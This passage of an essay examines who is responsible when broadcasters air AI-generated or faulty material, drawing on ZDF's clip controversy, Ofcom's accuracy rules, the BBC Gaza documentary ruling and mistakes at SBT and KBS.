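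A named approver at ZDF could have told managers on Monday morning whether a label had ever existed. Instead, ZDF published an explanation that it had to replace within a day or so, and the changing story probably did as much damage as the clip. Schausten reportedly admitted to staff that "we did not tell people the truth".

Naming the person responsible also makes sanctions possible. A reporter who knowingly breaks a rule, or an editor who approves items without opening them, should face consequences. Otherwise careful colleagues would have to compete with people who save time by not checking.

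But the inquiry should continue after someone has been identified. If the first person identified is always punished, staff will learn to keep quiet about their own mistakes. ZDF wants its staff to report errors openly, but its fast, public recall of a correspondent may have taught some of them not to. Aviation has long treated honest errors differently from reckless ones so that pilots will report near misses. A broadcaster could likewise choose not to punish an editor who completed the required checks and was fooled, or who reported a fault promptly, and discipline one who skipped the checks or hid the result.

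A broadcaster can identify the staff involved internally without naming them publicly. Viewers need to know that the broadcaster can trace a decision, and a senior editor can tell them so on air. They rarely need the name of a junior producer, who may face online abuse for a mistake that several people shared.

### Old rules for new pictures

In Britain, companies don't need Ofcom's permission to use AI, so a broadcaster has no official approval to cite in its defence if the result breaks a rule.

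The rules are older than the technology. If a British channel had aired ZDF's report, the natural starting point for both clips would have been Rule 5.1 of the Broadcasting Code, which requires news to be duly accurate. It is one of the rules Ofcom listed in its 2023 note. Ofcom could have decided the case without establishing whether software made either clip, because the rule concerns what viewers came to believe. The fictional flood documentary would raise different questions, because a false water level might be materially misleading and the recognisable shopkeeper could complain of unfairness.

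Presserat, the German Press Council, takes a similar position on newspapers and magazines. Publications that accept its code are responsible for all their editorial content, however they made it, and must label AI-generated pictures as symbolic images.

A general duty of accuracy does not need rewriting for each new generator, and a broadcaster cannot escape it by arguing that its software is not really AI. It is less helpful to an editor who wants to know in advance how much checking is enough, because it does not specify whether to run a reverse image search or how long to spend on one. Ofcom leaves broadcasters to work out the procedure and judges them on the outcome, which is fair to large organisations with compliance departments but harder on small stations.

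### What a production company left out

Ofcom's 2025 ruling on a BBC documentary shows how far a broadcaster's responsibility extends, although the case did not involve AI. On 17 February 2025, BBC Two showed *Gaza: How to Survive a Warzone*, produced by the independent company Hoyo Films and narrated by a 13-year-old boy. The film did not mention that the boy's father had been a deputy agriculture minister in Gaza's Hamas-run government. The BBC removed the film from iPlayer that month after the connection came to light, The Independent reported.

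Three people at Hoyo had known about the father's position, and BBC staff had not, according to a BBC review summarised in Particle.news' *Ofcom Orders BBC to Air Prime-Time Statement Over ‘Materially Misleading’ Gaza Documentary*. Hoyo therefore bears more of the first two kinds of responsibility than the BBC, because it had the information and did not pass it on.

Ofcom nevertheless held the BBC responsible, finding that the film had deprived viewers of information that might have been highly relevant to how they judged the narrator. It called this a serious breach of the rule against materially misleading factual programmes. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that Ofcom considered the BBC's apology, its promise to tighten its processes and its right to freedom of expression. None of these changed the finding. The BBC had to broadcast a statement of the findings on BBC Two at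 9 pm on 17 November 2025, nine months after the film aired on the same channel at the same time.

The same reasoning would apply to an undeclared generated shot. Suppose the flood documentary's producer had never told the broadcaster that AI made the flooded street, and the shot seriously misled viewers about the disaster. The broadcaster could show that it had asked, and that the producer had ticked "no" on the form. That might persuade Ofcom to be lenient and let the broadcaster recover its costs from the producer, but the programme would still have misled its viewers.

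A broadcaster is punished even if it did not know the footage was generated, because only the broadcaster is in a position to set the terms. It can put a question about AI in the contract, demand the project files and refuse to air a film until the producer answers. This can look harsh, but if ignorance were a defence, the safest policy would be to ask producers nothing.

Ofcom can also fine a licensee. In a case about the programme *Echoes of Truth*, which also did not involve AI, Ofcom fined Loveworld £200,000 and ordered it to broadcast a statement of the findings. Both sanctions apply to the licensee, which then has to decide what to do about its staff and suppliers.

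### Two errors with milder endings

Other broadcasters that aired faulty AI material in 2026 faced less controversy. The Brazilian channel SBT presented a generated image as news of misogyny at a petrol station. Like ZDF, it treated a fake as evidence of a real event, and it admitted the error. If viewers could identify the petrol station, its owner might have had a better legal claim than anyone in ZDF's Sora clip.

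After an expletive appeared in its Artemis II subtitles, KBS apologised and promised to improve the subtitling software's filtering. No editor had approved the subtitle, so there was no obvious person to discipline.

The difference in treatment is partly fair, since a misheard word is embarrassing, whereas a fabricated arrest may change what viewers believe about a government. But the difference also gives managers a bad incentive. A correspondent lost her post over the failure at ZDF, where people reviewed the report, while the failure at KBS, where nobody could review the subtitles in time, was treated as a technical problem. A manager who wanted to protect staff from blame might conclude that it is safer to give them nothing to approve. To avoid rewarding that choice, a regulator or supervisory council should ask whoever decided to air unreviewed material to defend that decision as thoroughly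 as an editor would have to defend an approval.
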